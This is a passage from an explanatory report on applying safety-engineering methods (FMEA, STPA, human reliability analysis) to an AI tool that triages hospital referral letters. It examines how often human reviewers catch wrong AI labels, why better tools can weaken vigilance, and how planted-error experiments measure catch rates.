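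Khlaaf (2023) raises a more basic objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*: FMEA suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic. They have a definite cause and continue until somebody changes the design. If the referral tool tends to overlook symptoms that come after a long medical history, it will do so whenever a letter has that structure. The occurrence score then depends on how GPs write, and a new letter template could raise it from 4 to 9 within a week.

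This objection applies most strongly to the scores. A team can list failure modes, effects and causes without assuming that anything fails at random, and Khlaaf accepts FMEA as part of a broader analysis of the whole system. Khlaaf also recommends defining the conditions under which an AI system is meant to work properly, an idea from self-driving cars. For the referral tool, those conditions might be typed letters about adults, complete scans and no more than 30 letters per clinician per hour. The Monday after the holiday would fall outside these conditions, and the hospital would have to decide in advance what to do on such a day.

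### Tracing an unsafe decision with STPA

Slides published by INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, describe a spacecraft that shut down its descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Its landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated this as a touchdown. The software requirements did not mention such signals. The slides class this kind of problem as "unsafe but not unreliable", and a search for broken parts would probably miss it.

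STPA is designed to find these problems. Its standard text is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). The referral example here follows the handbook's definitions, as quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

**Losses, hazards and constraints.** A *loss* is damage to something that stakeholders value. Here, it is joint damage that earlier treatment would have limited. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Here, a patient who needs an appointment within a month has a later date or no date at all. The *constraint* turns the hazard into a requirement that every such patient must have an appointment within a month. Neither the hazard nor the constraint refers to the AI tool or the clinician, so the team can consider controls anywhere in the system.

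**The control structure.** The team then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. The clinician controls the booking system by confirming or changing labels, and the feedback is whatever appears on the screen. A manager controls the clinician's workload and receives a count of cleared letters. Before anyone has proposed a failure, the diagram shows that clinicians never learn what happened to patients they labelled "routine", and that the manager's daily count measures speed but not mistakes.

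**Unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe in four ways, and the team considers each for the action "confirm routine".

| How the action is unsafe | In the referral example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it | The clinician leaves the letter in the queue, and the patient has no date |
| The controller takes it when it causes a hazard | The clinician confirms "routine" for an urgent letter |
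| The timing or order is wrong | The clinician confirms "routine" before the second page of the letter arrives |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | "Routine" stays in force after the GP writes again to report that the patient is worse |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) offers a useful model, in which a controller forms beliefs from its feedback and then chooses an action that fits them. In the paper's spacecraft example, the computer disables the thruster because it has a false record of being on the ground, created when vibrating legs set off the touchdown sensor. In the referral example, the clinician confirms "routine" because she believes the letter is about osteoarthritis, and she believes this because the summary mentions nothing else.

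Taking feedback, beliefs and decisions in turn gives the team at least six causes of the unsafe action "clinician confirms 'routine' for an urgent letter":

- The summary leaves out the swollen joints.
- The scanner has dropped the page that describes them.
- After months of correct labels, the clinician assumes that the tool has already ruled out inflammatory disease.
- The screen pre-selects "routine", so pressing the Enter key is enough to confirm it.
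- The backlog leaves 20 seconds for each letter.
- Changing a label means filing a report, while confirming it does not.

Harm can also follow a correct decision, for example when the booking system ignores the clinician's correction. The fault then lies in how the system carries out the action, so the team needs a separate scenario for it. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for writing scenarios, both to help beginners who get stuck and to help reviewers find missing scenarios.

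Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that analyzing a system with only 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 loss scenarios, so a hospital with limited time should begin with the one or two actions that could hurt somebody most.

### Matching each cause to a control

A design control for the referral tool can *prevent* the wrong confirmation, help the clinician *detect* the wrong label, *contain* the error after confirmation so that it does not lead to a late appointment, or *reverse* it by moving the appointment before the delay does damage. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) look for controls in a similar sequence: prevent the hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, and make the loss less severe.

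Each control in the table below has an owner, because a shared responsibility is easy to neglect. Each also has a test with a pass mark, for the same reason that a scenario needs a response measure. The last row deals with an error that persists after the clinician has confirmed it. The numbers are invented.

| Cause | Control | Type | Owner | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary omits the swollen joints | Show the full letter beside the label | Detect | Software supplier | Open 50 letters in which the decisive fact comes late | The fact is visible without a click in all 50 |
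| Scanner drops a page | Compare the page count with the GP's cover sheet and refuse to label an incomplete letter | Prevent | IT department | Send 40 letters with a page missing | The system refuses all 40 |
| Clinician assumes the tool has ruled out inflammatory disease | Run a separate rule that searches the full letter for new joint swelling or lost function, and book any match within a month whatever the label | Contain | Lead rheumatologist | Confirm "routine" for 100 urgent letters | At least 95 patients get a date within a month |
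| Screen pre-selects "routine" | Start with neither label selected | Prevent | Interface designer | Try to confirm 20 letters without choosing a label | No attempt succeeds |
| Backlog leaves 20 seconds per letter | Limit each clinician to 30 letters an hour and call in a colleague when the queue grows | Prevent | Clinic manager | Simulate a queue of 180 letters | Nobody exceeds 30 an hour, and every letter has a decision within two working days |
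| Changing a label means filing a report | Make changing a label as quick as confirming it | Prevent | Clinical director | Time 20 confirmations and 20 changes | Average times differ by less than two seconds |
| Nobody looks at the label again after booking | Tell patients their label and give them a number to call if they have swollen joints or get worse | Reverse | Booking office manager | Make 20 test calls describing the woman's symptoms | All 20 callers get an appointment within a month |

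Some of these tests only show that the hospital has installed the control. The first test confirms that the swollen joints appear on the screen, but it does not show that a clinician will notice them. Experiments with real reviewers are needed to find out whether such controls improve the catch rate.

New controls can create new hazards. The pass mark for the workload limit has two parts because a simple limit would leave urgent letters waiting in the queue, which is the first type of unsafe action in the STPA table. The team should check each new control against all four types before adopting it.

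A completed table can also support an *assurance case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets its requirements. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, combine STPA with assurance cases and apply the result to an AI system that shortlists job applicants. They criticise ethics checklists for consisting mostly of yes-or-no questions that give developers little guidance on what to do next. A row in the hospital's table gives more guidance because a failed test points to a particular control and a person responsible for it.

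### Using a catalogue of controls

A team that cannot think of a control for a cause can look through existing lists. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 measures for reducing AI risk from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. It sorts 815 of them into four categories (governance and oversight, technical and security, operational process, and transparency and accountability) with 23 subcategories; the other 16 did not fit.

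Of these subcategories, the hospital could apply staged deployment by introducing the tool in one department before extending it to others. For post-deployment monitoring, it could check a sample of "routine" labels each week, and for incident response, it could plan how to find and rebook patients after discovering a fault.

However, a catalogue is a poor place to start. Only seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their measures to the risks they are supposed to reduce, while two do so indirectly and four not at all. A team that begins with the list can therefore adopt reasonable-looking measures without knowing whether any of them would have helped the woman with swollen joints, which is the weakness of a checklist review. None of the 23 subcategories specifically covers the screen on which a person checks an AI recommendation, although individual entries may be relevant. Hong and colleagues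 would like a catalogue of common measures at this level, including interface design and human oversight. Saeri and colleagues classified the measures but did not test whether they work, so the catalogue is a source of ideas to try, and a measure's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

### Assuming that the reviewer approves everything

The team now assumes that the clinician confirms every label the tool produces, and asks what else would stop a wrong label from harming a patient. Few clinicians behave like this all the time, but assuming the worst case quickly shows the team which controls work independently of the clinician and which only help an attentive one.

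| Control | If the clinician confirms every label |
|---|---|
| Full letter beside the label | No effect, because the clinician does not act on it |
| Page count | Still works, but only for incomplete letters |
| Separate rule for swelling and lost function | Still works for letters that the rule recognises |
| No pre-selected label | No effect, because the clinician chooses the tool's label |
| Limit of 30 letters an hour | No effect, because the extra time goes unused |
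| Equal effort to change or confirm | No effect, because the clinician never changes a label |
| Patient information and phone line | Still works if the patient calls and the booking office responds |

Four of the seven controls depend entirely on the reviewer. In the original design, all of the hospital's controls did. The four are still worth having because they may help a clinician catch more errors, but the hospital should count them as a single layer of protection.

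The Monday letter shows how much the other three contribute. All its pages arrived, so the page count makes no difference. The separate rule finds the swollen joints and books an appointment within a month. If the GP had written "puffy knuckles" instead, the rule might have missed them, and the patient would have had to realise that "routine" was wrong and call the hospital. Someone who speaks little English or trusts the hospital's judgement may not do that, so the phone line is a weak last defence, though it is far better than an eleven-month wait with no way to correct the error.

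The separate rule must also be independent of the tool. If it searched the two-line summary instead of the letter, it would miss the same symptoms as the tool for the same reason. A second language model reading the full letter might also share some of the first one's mistakes. The 100 test letters should therefore include as many as possible that the tool has mislabelled, because a rule that finds 95 of 100 ordinary urgent letters could still miss most of the mislabelled ones the hospital needs it to catch.

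Controls that do not need the reviewer have drawbacks too. Suppose that 160 of the 180 letters on that Monday really are routine and that the rule matches 40 of them. The clinic would need 40 additional early appointments, and patients with inflammatory arthritis might wait longer. The hospital could allow a second clinician to release these appointments, but that brings back a human check, so the team has to apply the worst-case assumption again. A good arrangement is for the patient to keep the early appointment unless the second clinician releases it. If that clinician is too busy to look, the hospital wastes an appointment but nobody waits eleven months. This protection would be lost if the clinician pressed the release button out of habit.

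If every control depends on someone catching the error, the hospital can narrow what the tool is allowed to do. For example, the tool could move letters it considers urgent to the front of the queue and leave the others unlabelled. Clinicians would read the unlabelled letters as they did before the hospital bought the tool, with no "routine" recommendation to accept, so the tool would save less time. The hospital could also accept the risk, but it should then record that its only protection is a person checking the recommendations, and that it may not know how often that person catches errors.

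Khlaaf argues that leaving the role of the "human in the loop" vague obscures the risks of relying on that person. Drawing on an existing typology, Khlaaf distinguishes roles that include correcting outputs, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and merely being a "warm body". The worst-case assumption makes the role specific because the team has to write down every harm that only this person would prevent.

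### Hazard analyses of AI systems

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a system in which unsafe approvals could cause immediate physical harm. MammoBot is a research prototype with two robotic arms that support patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Radiographers cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. The team mapped the procedure in eight stages with radiographers, radiologists and robotics specialists, and consulted a spinal injury charity.

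The team first used SHARD, in which analysts take each step of a process and ask what would happen if it were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong in value. They then used STPA to examine what radiographers and patients might do. They found 35 unsafe actions, such as approving a movement plan without reviewing its safety margins, and seven common errors that could occur at any stage, including excessive trust in automation. Many of the hazards came from timing and misunderstanding, without any component failing. The team tightened all 19 of the original requirements and added eight new ones.

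Some of the resulting controls pass the worst-case test well. One new requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed. Even if the radiographer confirms everything, the other three conditions must still be met. Another requires critical actions to be confirmed in several steps or by several sources. This would help here only if the confirmations came from different sources, because a radiographer who confirms everything would also confirm every step.

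Other controls would fail. For excessive trust in automation, the design recommendation is "Require human confirmation", which relies on the person whose trust is the problem. The same row also lists independent monitoring, which could still work. For missed unsafe motion caused by automation bias, the recommendation is to encourage human oversight, with additional sensors as the protection. The sensors would still work, but the oversight relies on the person who has the bias.

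Sensors can measure whether an arm is moving, so the system can prevent the robot from proceeding whatever the radiographer approves. The hospital has no sensor for whether a referral is urgent. Its separate rule is another imperfect way of judging urgency from the letter, so the rule's error rate matters much more.

Hong and colleagues found a similar dependence on people in a much less dangerous product, a chatbot that recommends walking trails. Their first plan included a dashboard for monitoring problems. When they analysed it with STPA, they realised that nothing ensured an operator would look at the dashboard, recognise a problem or keep paying attention after too many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alerts and a person to check in with the operator every month. If the operator ignored every alert, the monthly check would be the main defence,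 and a problem could go unnoticed for weeks.

Hong and colleagues mainly wanted to show that a language model could reduce the work involved in STPA. They used one to identify 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They then examined controls for three of the 50 hazards. The model made it quick and inexpensive to list possibilities, but people still had to judge which ones mattered. Someone approving 1,159 plausible hazards is in much the same position as the clinician with 180 letters, and Hong and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the model.

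Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested the quality of such output more directly. They gave GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed, a diagram of an aircraft braking system and asked for 50 unsafe actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the actions and 49 of the scenarios correct and useful. Earlier studies, with older models and different prompts, had found that at most about half of the output was correct.

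The result for scenarios is probably too favorable. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned hazards from unrelated systems that the researchers included in the prompt, such as a satellite failing to collect data. The judges accepted all 22 as correct and useful, although these hazards have little to do with aircraft brakes. The example also came from the public STPA handbook, which the model may have seen in training. The researchers measured how many suggestions were good, but not how many important scenarios were missing. For a safety review, a missing scenario is usually the more serious problem, so a team should write its own scenarios before asking a model for more.

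None of these studies shows that hazard analysis of an AI system reduced harm. Hong and colleagues argued for a method and illustrated it, while Raeisdanaei and colleagues assessed a list. Stefanakos and colleagues worked from a model of the procedure and expert judgement, and say their requirements are not evidence of assured safety. They plan usability studies, simulations and eventually clinical trials, which could show whether the controls work with real radiographers and patients.

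Practitioners were already asking for such evidence in 2022, when Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies who managed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. Many already knew something similar to FMEA, but they noticed that it gave them no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. They found STPA better in this respect but expected it to require more training and cooperation between teams. Several doubted that they could score the likelihood of harms nobody had yet seen. Participants gave first impressions, mostly in sessions of about an hour, and ran out of time to comment properly on loss scenarios, the step in which a team finds the causes its controls have to address.

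Rismani and colleagues point out that accidents fell significantly in fields such as aerospace and medical devices after engineers adopted safety engineering. This is a reason to try these methods on AI, but those fields also changed their regulations and organisations at the time, so the improvement cannot be credited to FMEA or STPA alone. The interviewees wanted to see concrete results before adopting STPA, and the paper called for studies of how well both methods identify and manage risks in practice.

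## Calculating how many errors get through

To estimate how many patients will get the wrong appointment, the team needs three rates instead of FMEA ranks: how often the tool is wrong, how often somebody actually checks its recommendation, and how often such a check catches the error.

errors passed = cases × error rate × (1 − share truly checked × catch rate)

Suppose the tool labels 1,000 letters a week and gets 40 of them (4%) wrong. If clinicians check every letter and catch 60% of the errors, 40 × (1 − 0.6) = 16 get through. If they check only 70% of the letters and confirm the labels on the rest without reading them, they catch 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the errors, and about 23 get through.

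If 30% of the letters go unread, at least 12 errors get through, even if clinicians catch every error in the letters they do read. The hospital then cannot meet its target of correcting 95 of every 100 mislabelled urgent letters.

The formula is exact when both the share checked and the catch rate refer to wrong recommendations. A hospital is more likely to know what share of all letters its clinicians check, and using that figure assumes that they check wrong labels as often as right ones. But the tool may be more likely to mislabel long letters with a complicated history, and hurried clinicians may be more likely to skip them. If clinicians checked 70% of all letters but only half of the mislabelled ones, 28 errors would get through instead of 23.

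### Correct recommendations that reviewers reject

The other 960 labels are right. If clinicians check every label and wrongly reject 10% of the correct ones, they reject 96 correct labels and catch 24 wrong ones, so four out of five of their rejections are mistakes.

The effect of these rejections depends on what happens next. If each rejected label sends the letter to a rheumatologist for a five-minute reading, the 120 rejections take ten hours a week. But the example has only two labels, so a clinician who rejects a correct one replaces it with the wrong one. The hospital then ends the week with 16 + 96 = 112 wrong labels, compared with 40 without review. With these numbers, review reduces the total only if the false rejection rate is below 2.5%.

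The two kinds of mistake are not equally serious, but the total counts them the same. Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong labels are "routine" for urgent patients, and that 100 of the 960 correct labels are "urgent". Clinicians who catch 60% of errors correct 12 of the 20 "routine" labels and miss 8. If they also reject 10% of the correct "urgent" labels, they give 10 other patients a twelve-month wait. In total, 18 urgent patients wait too long, compared with 20 if clinicians had accepted every label. Real clinicians are probably more reluctant to downgrade a letter than to upgrade one. If they wrongly downgraded only 2 of the 100, the total would fall to 10. The hospital therefore has to measure how often clinicians catch wrong labels and how often they reject correct ones, separately for "urgent" and "routine" labels.

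### Why a better tool may help less than expected

Suppose the supplier halves the tool's error rate to 2%. If clinicians still catch 60% of the errors, the number that get through also halves, from 16 to 8. But if they relax and catch only 30%, 20 × 0.7 = 14 errors get through. The improvement disappears at a catch rate of 20%, and below that more errors get through than with the old tool.

The hospital might not notice. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect. Here, the number detected falls from 24 a week to 6. A manager who counts corrections would see a 75% drop and might credit the tool with all of it, although the number of errors reaching patients has fallen by only an eighth.

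A more accurate tool also tends to get more work. If the hospital extended it to another department with 1,000 letters a week, the same rates would let 28 errors through in total. (Whether patients are worse off depends on how many mistakes the second department made before.)

All of this is arithmetic except the fall in the catch rate, which is an assumption. Experiments with planted errors and studies of how often people miss rare targets can test it. Economists have also tried to explain why the catch rate might fall.

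### Paying for vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox". Their research shows that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI system becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. An organisation may then rationally delay adopting the system, accept its occasional failures without human review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

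Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the person fails to correct it. The person's effort therefore matters only when the AI is wrong, so a person whose pay depends on the accuracy of the final output gains less from effort as AI errors become rarer.

In a simplified calculation for the hospital, the bonus needed to make reading worthwhile rises quickly as errors become rarer. Suppose a clinician regards reading a full letter as £1 worth of effort, and reading raises her chance of catching an error from zero to 60%. With a 4% error rate, reading makes a correct final label 0.04 × 0.6 = 2.4 percentage points more likely. A bonus for each correct label would therefore have to be at least £1 ÷ 0.024, or about £42. The minimum would be about £83 at an error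 rate of 2%, and about £1,667 at 0.1%. The hospital would pay the bonus on nearly every letter, since nearly every label is correct.

Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More complex bonus schemes may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. This also applies to random spot checks of finished work, because most outputs in a random sample are correct whether or not anybody read them.

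Their solution is for the organisation to plant AI errors in a small share of cases where it knows the correct answer, and to pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. If the hospital planted errors in 2% of letters, the bonus would need to be about £83 per planted error caught. Clinicians would catch about 12 a week, so the bonuses would total £1,000 a week, compared with about £41,000 a week for a bonus on every correct label. The cost would stay the same however accurate the tool became.

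These results are theorems about a reviewer who knows the error rate, weighs only pay against effort, and cannot be fined. They also require planted errors to look like natural ones, which Yin and colleagues recognise is difficult in practice. A salaried rheumatologist has other reasons to read a letter carefully, so the £42 figure is not a prediction about her. Wharton's summary claims that professional norms are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That claim needs to be tested by experiment, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in human-AI collaboration as largely unexplored.

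Related models make other assumptions about effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as AI quality rises, so a better algorithm can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the outcome depends on how far workers misjudge what the AI can do. Neither model makes a lower catch rate inevitable, and each includes a factor the hospital could change. For example, the hospital could make checking easier. If a better screen halved the cost of reading a letter to 50p, every bonus in the calculation above would also halve.

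The hospital could also ask clinicians to check fewer letters. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The best policy in the study automated the confident cases and gave the uncertain ones to people. Suppose 800 of the hospital's 1,000 letters get a confident label, 8 of them wrong, and the other 200 contain the remaining 32 errors. Clinicians reading only the 200 would have five times as long for each, but they would need to catch 75% of the errors there to keep the total missed at the original 16. No clinician would check for the eight confident errors, so the hospital would need another control for them, such as the separate rule that searches for swollen joints.

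### When the letters exceed the time available

Even a motivated clinician needs enough time to review. In Naito's model, review is real only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time reviewers have. On the Monday after the holiday, 180 letters at two minutes each need six hours, and the clinician has one. She can properly check at most 30 letters, or one in six. About seven of the 180 labels are wrong, and with a 60% catch rate she would correct fewer than one of them on average. She could instead give every letter 20 seconds, but her catch rate would probably fall. Naito cites evidence of this from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, which were on average less valid.

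Naito then shows that if the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload must eventually exceed capacity. Hiring only delays this. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years.

The theorem is of little use for assessing a particular hospital without the growth rate. If reviewers have 50% more time than they need, growth of 30% a year uses up the margin in about 18 months, while growth of 3% takes nearly 14 years. Naito is writing about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody can use AI to submit more material, and expressly excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls its caseload. Referrals fall in between. The number of patients limits the number of letters, but GPs who draft with AI could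 send longer ones, which would take longer to read.

Naito proposes limiting reviewers' hours and making it more costly to submit large amounts of complex material. In simulations, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with expanding review alone. However, the parameter ranges were assumed, and in most runs the advantage disappeared if the effect on workload wore off within about six years. Limiting hours keeps each review genuine, but the excess goes into a queue that can grow indefinitely. The queue delays a patent application, but for the woman with swollen joints, a long enough delay is itself the harm that the review was supposed to prevent.

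### Adding a second reviewer

If two clinicians each miss 40% of wrong labels, and their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of wrong labels get past both. Of the 40 errors, about 6 get through, compared with 16 with one clinician. But a second clinician who can see that a colleague has approved the label may look less carefully, and then the misses are no longer independent.

*Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the equations from the handbook's final edition, published in 1983. In the table, N is the second reviewer's miss rate when they work independently, which is 0.4 here.

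| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed | Both miss | Errors passed out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N = 40% | 16% | 6.4 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 = 43% | 17% | 6.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 = 49% | 19% | 7.8 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 = 70% | 28% | 11.2 |
| Complete | 100% | 40% | 16 |

Dependence matters even more when the reviewers are good. If each missed 1% of errors, both would miss the same error about 1 time in 200 under high dependence, which is fifty times as often as the 1 in 10,000 expected if they were independent.

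The multiplication is sound, but the weights behind the levels are guesses. Yang and Park note that Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure dependence, using student operators in a nuclear plant simulator. They estimated degrees of dependence from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions, on a scale where "moderate" is 14% and "high" is 50%. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two joint failures. The list includes no pairs with zero joint failures, which probably pushes the estimates up.

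Two clinicians can also miss the same errors without communicating. Suppose half of the wrong labels are easy to spot, with a miss rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 70%. Each clinician still misses 40% overall, but both miss (0.1² + 0.7²) ÷ 2 = 25% of the wrong labels, because the same letters are hard for both. If both read only the two-line summary that omits the swollen joints, a second reviewer adds nothing for that patient. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

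Hospitals already have experience of this with medication. Human Reliability (2024), a consultancy, summarises a study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with mandatory double-checking more than 90% of the time, but checked truly independently in only 1% of administrations. The researchers found no significant association between mandatory double-checking and medication errors. For referrals, the hospital could hide the first clinician's decision from the second and show both of them the full letter.

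A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If either clinician can change a label and each independently rejects 10% of correct labels, together they reject 19%, or 182 of the 960.

### Borrowing figures from other industries

Swain and Guttmann include a table of probabilities that a checker will fail to detect somebody else's errors, which a team without its own measurements may be tempted to use. They derived these from sources that included plant experience, simulators, artificial tasks and expert opinion, and considered them adequate for comparing arrangements within a nuclear plant and for rough comparisons between plants. Predicting how many urgent referrals a rheumatologist will miss is a much more ambitious use.

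Chemical engineers use a simpler convention called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate an accident's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the event that starts it by the failure probability of each independent layer of protection. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether an operator's response to an alarm qualifies for one "credit", meaning a failure probability of 0.1. If the hospital used this figure, it would estimate that 4 of its 40 errors get through, but the true number in the example is 16.

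According to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), to earn this credit a protection layer must be independent of the initiating event and of other layers, capable of doing its job, maintained, and validated to give the claimed probability. Because human error rates are hard to establish at a particular site, some companies give people no credit. Slides from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2016), rule out credit where the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, or has other demands on their time.

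The original design meets neither of HSE's conditions, because the clinician relies on a summary written by the tool she is checking and has 179 other letters. Her task also differs from that of an operator responding to an alarm, because nothing alerts her to the one bad label among 24 good ones. With a well-designed screen and plenty of time, she might do better than the chemical industry's figure of 0.1, or she might do much worse, but that figure is not evidence either way.

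### A simulation of benefit payments

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) shows how much can depend on an assumed human correction rate. SNAP is the main US food assistance programme. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the cost of those benefits. Chohlas-Wood used real audit records to simulate three ways of finding caseworkers' errors before payment. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and experienced staff search the riskiest. In the second, AI flags specific discrepancies for staff to confirm. The third combines the two, with staff checking the flags first and then searching unflagged cases.

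The simulation assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the case file and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags. Together they correct 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of visible errors, just as the share checked is multiplied by the catch rate. An ordinary search takes 10 minutes for each part of a case, compared with 5 minutes for a flag, and succeeds 50% of the time. Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the threshold, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk ranking 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where risk ranking and the combined method both reached the target, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much staff time.

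| Assumption changed | AI flags alone | Combined method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Staff correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 | 25 |
| AI flags 100% of visible errors | 21 | 27 |

Human errors harm the combined method more than AI errors do. If the AI flags nothing in a case, staff may still search it later, but once they dismiss a real flag, nobody looks at the case again. This weakness comes from the order of the steps, so a hospital that treats a clinician's confirmation as final has it too.

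The cost advantage depends much more on the assumptions. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of ordinary searches from 50% to 80%, risk ranking cost only 2.8 times as much as the combined method, and both brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold. The combined method remained cheaper in most jurisdictions in every variation, but no variation let the correction rate change in response to the AI. Staff were still assumed to correct 80% of flagged errors when the AI detected every error. The vigilance models cast doubt on that kind of assumption, although the problem may be smaller here because four out of five flags are real, whereas the clinician sees mostly correct labels. Chohlas-Wood recommends pilots that measure how accurately and quickly staff resolve flags in their normal work.

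## Experiments that plant wrong recommendations

The 60% catch rate in the hospital's calculation and the 80% in Chohlas-Wood's simulation were both assumptions. The hospital cannot work out the real rate from its log, because nobody knows at the time which labels are wrong. Experimenters can measure a catch rate by using *planted errors*, wrong recommendations that they deliberately insert in cases where they know the right answer, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

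Such experiments have produced very different figures. In one, inexperienced radiologists gave the right answer for about 20% of the X-rays that came with wrong advice. In another, army cadets switched to the wrong answer in fewer than 10% of the trials with wrong advice. Much of the difference comes from the tasks, the people and the method of counting, so a hospital that wants a figure for its own clinicians needs to run its own test.

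### Building the test

The hospital first needs letters with a known answer, so it must exclude those on which specialists disagree. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) made a similar selection in *EduPanel*, when they tested whether 12 people with teaching experience would notice wrong scores from an AI system that rates teaching videos. They altered 34 of the system's scores but discarded eight, because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video.

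Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. The narrator of one video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, and only the AI system flagged it. For the referral test, the hospital could use old letters about patients whom a specialist has since diagnosed. It should also confirm that each letter contained the evidence for urgency when it arrived, since no clinician can catch an error that the letter gives no sign of.

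The planted errors have to be believable, and the best ones are mistakes the tool has really made. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used a real model that had performed well in the laboratory but correctly classified only 12 of 21 sets of hospital X-rays. If the hospital has too few real mistakes and has to write some, each wrong label needs a summary to match. Otherwise, a clinician may catch the error only because the two conflict, as when "routine" appears above a summary that mentions swollen joints.

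The test set should cover both earlier scenarios (the full letter beside a wrong label, and the incomplete summary) and routine letters that the tool marked "urgent". The hospital should report a catch rate for each type, because an average could hide that clinicians miss nearly every error that comes with an incomplete summary.

Most researchers plant far more errors than a working tool would make. Dong and colleagues altered 28% of the scores they showed, and other experimenters have made half of the advice wrong. The hospital's tool is wrong 4% of the time. People who see frequent mistakes may become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work, so the hospital should keep the rate of planted errors as close to 4% as it can.

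Some clinicians should sort the same letters without the tool, because people also make mistakes without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant and some without. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of the assisted consultations. The software also generated suggestions in the background of the unassisted consultations, and there the doctors matched the wrong ones 38.8% of the time without seeing them. The visible advice therefore accounts for at most the 17-point difference, and the study was too small to rule out chance.

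Researchers can also record each person's judgement before and after the advice, which shows directly whether the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from the hospital's clinicians, who see the label first. (Experiments that compare interfaces can test whether committing first protects reviewers.) The hospital would get a more realistic result by giving one group the live screen and another group only the letters.

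Finally, the test needs to reproduce the conditions of the Monday after the holiday, with 180 letters in an hour, the usual screen and the usual interruptions. Dong and colleagues warned participants that the assistant could be wrong and told them to verify its output, but did not mention that they had altered scores. The hospital could do the same and explain the test afterwards.

### Measuring detection with d′

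A clinician who rejects every label has a perfect catch rate but also rejects every correct label. *Signal detection theory* uses separate measures for how well a person can tell wrong labels from right ones and how readily the person rejects a label.

| | Clinician rejects the label | Clinician accepts the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Label right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

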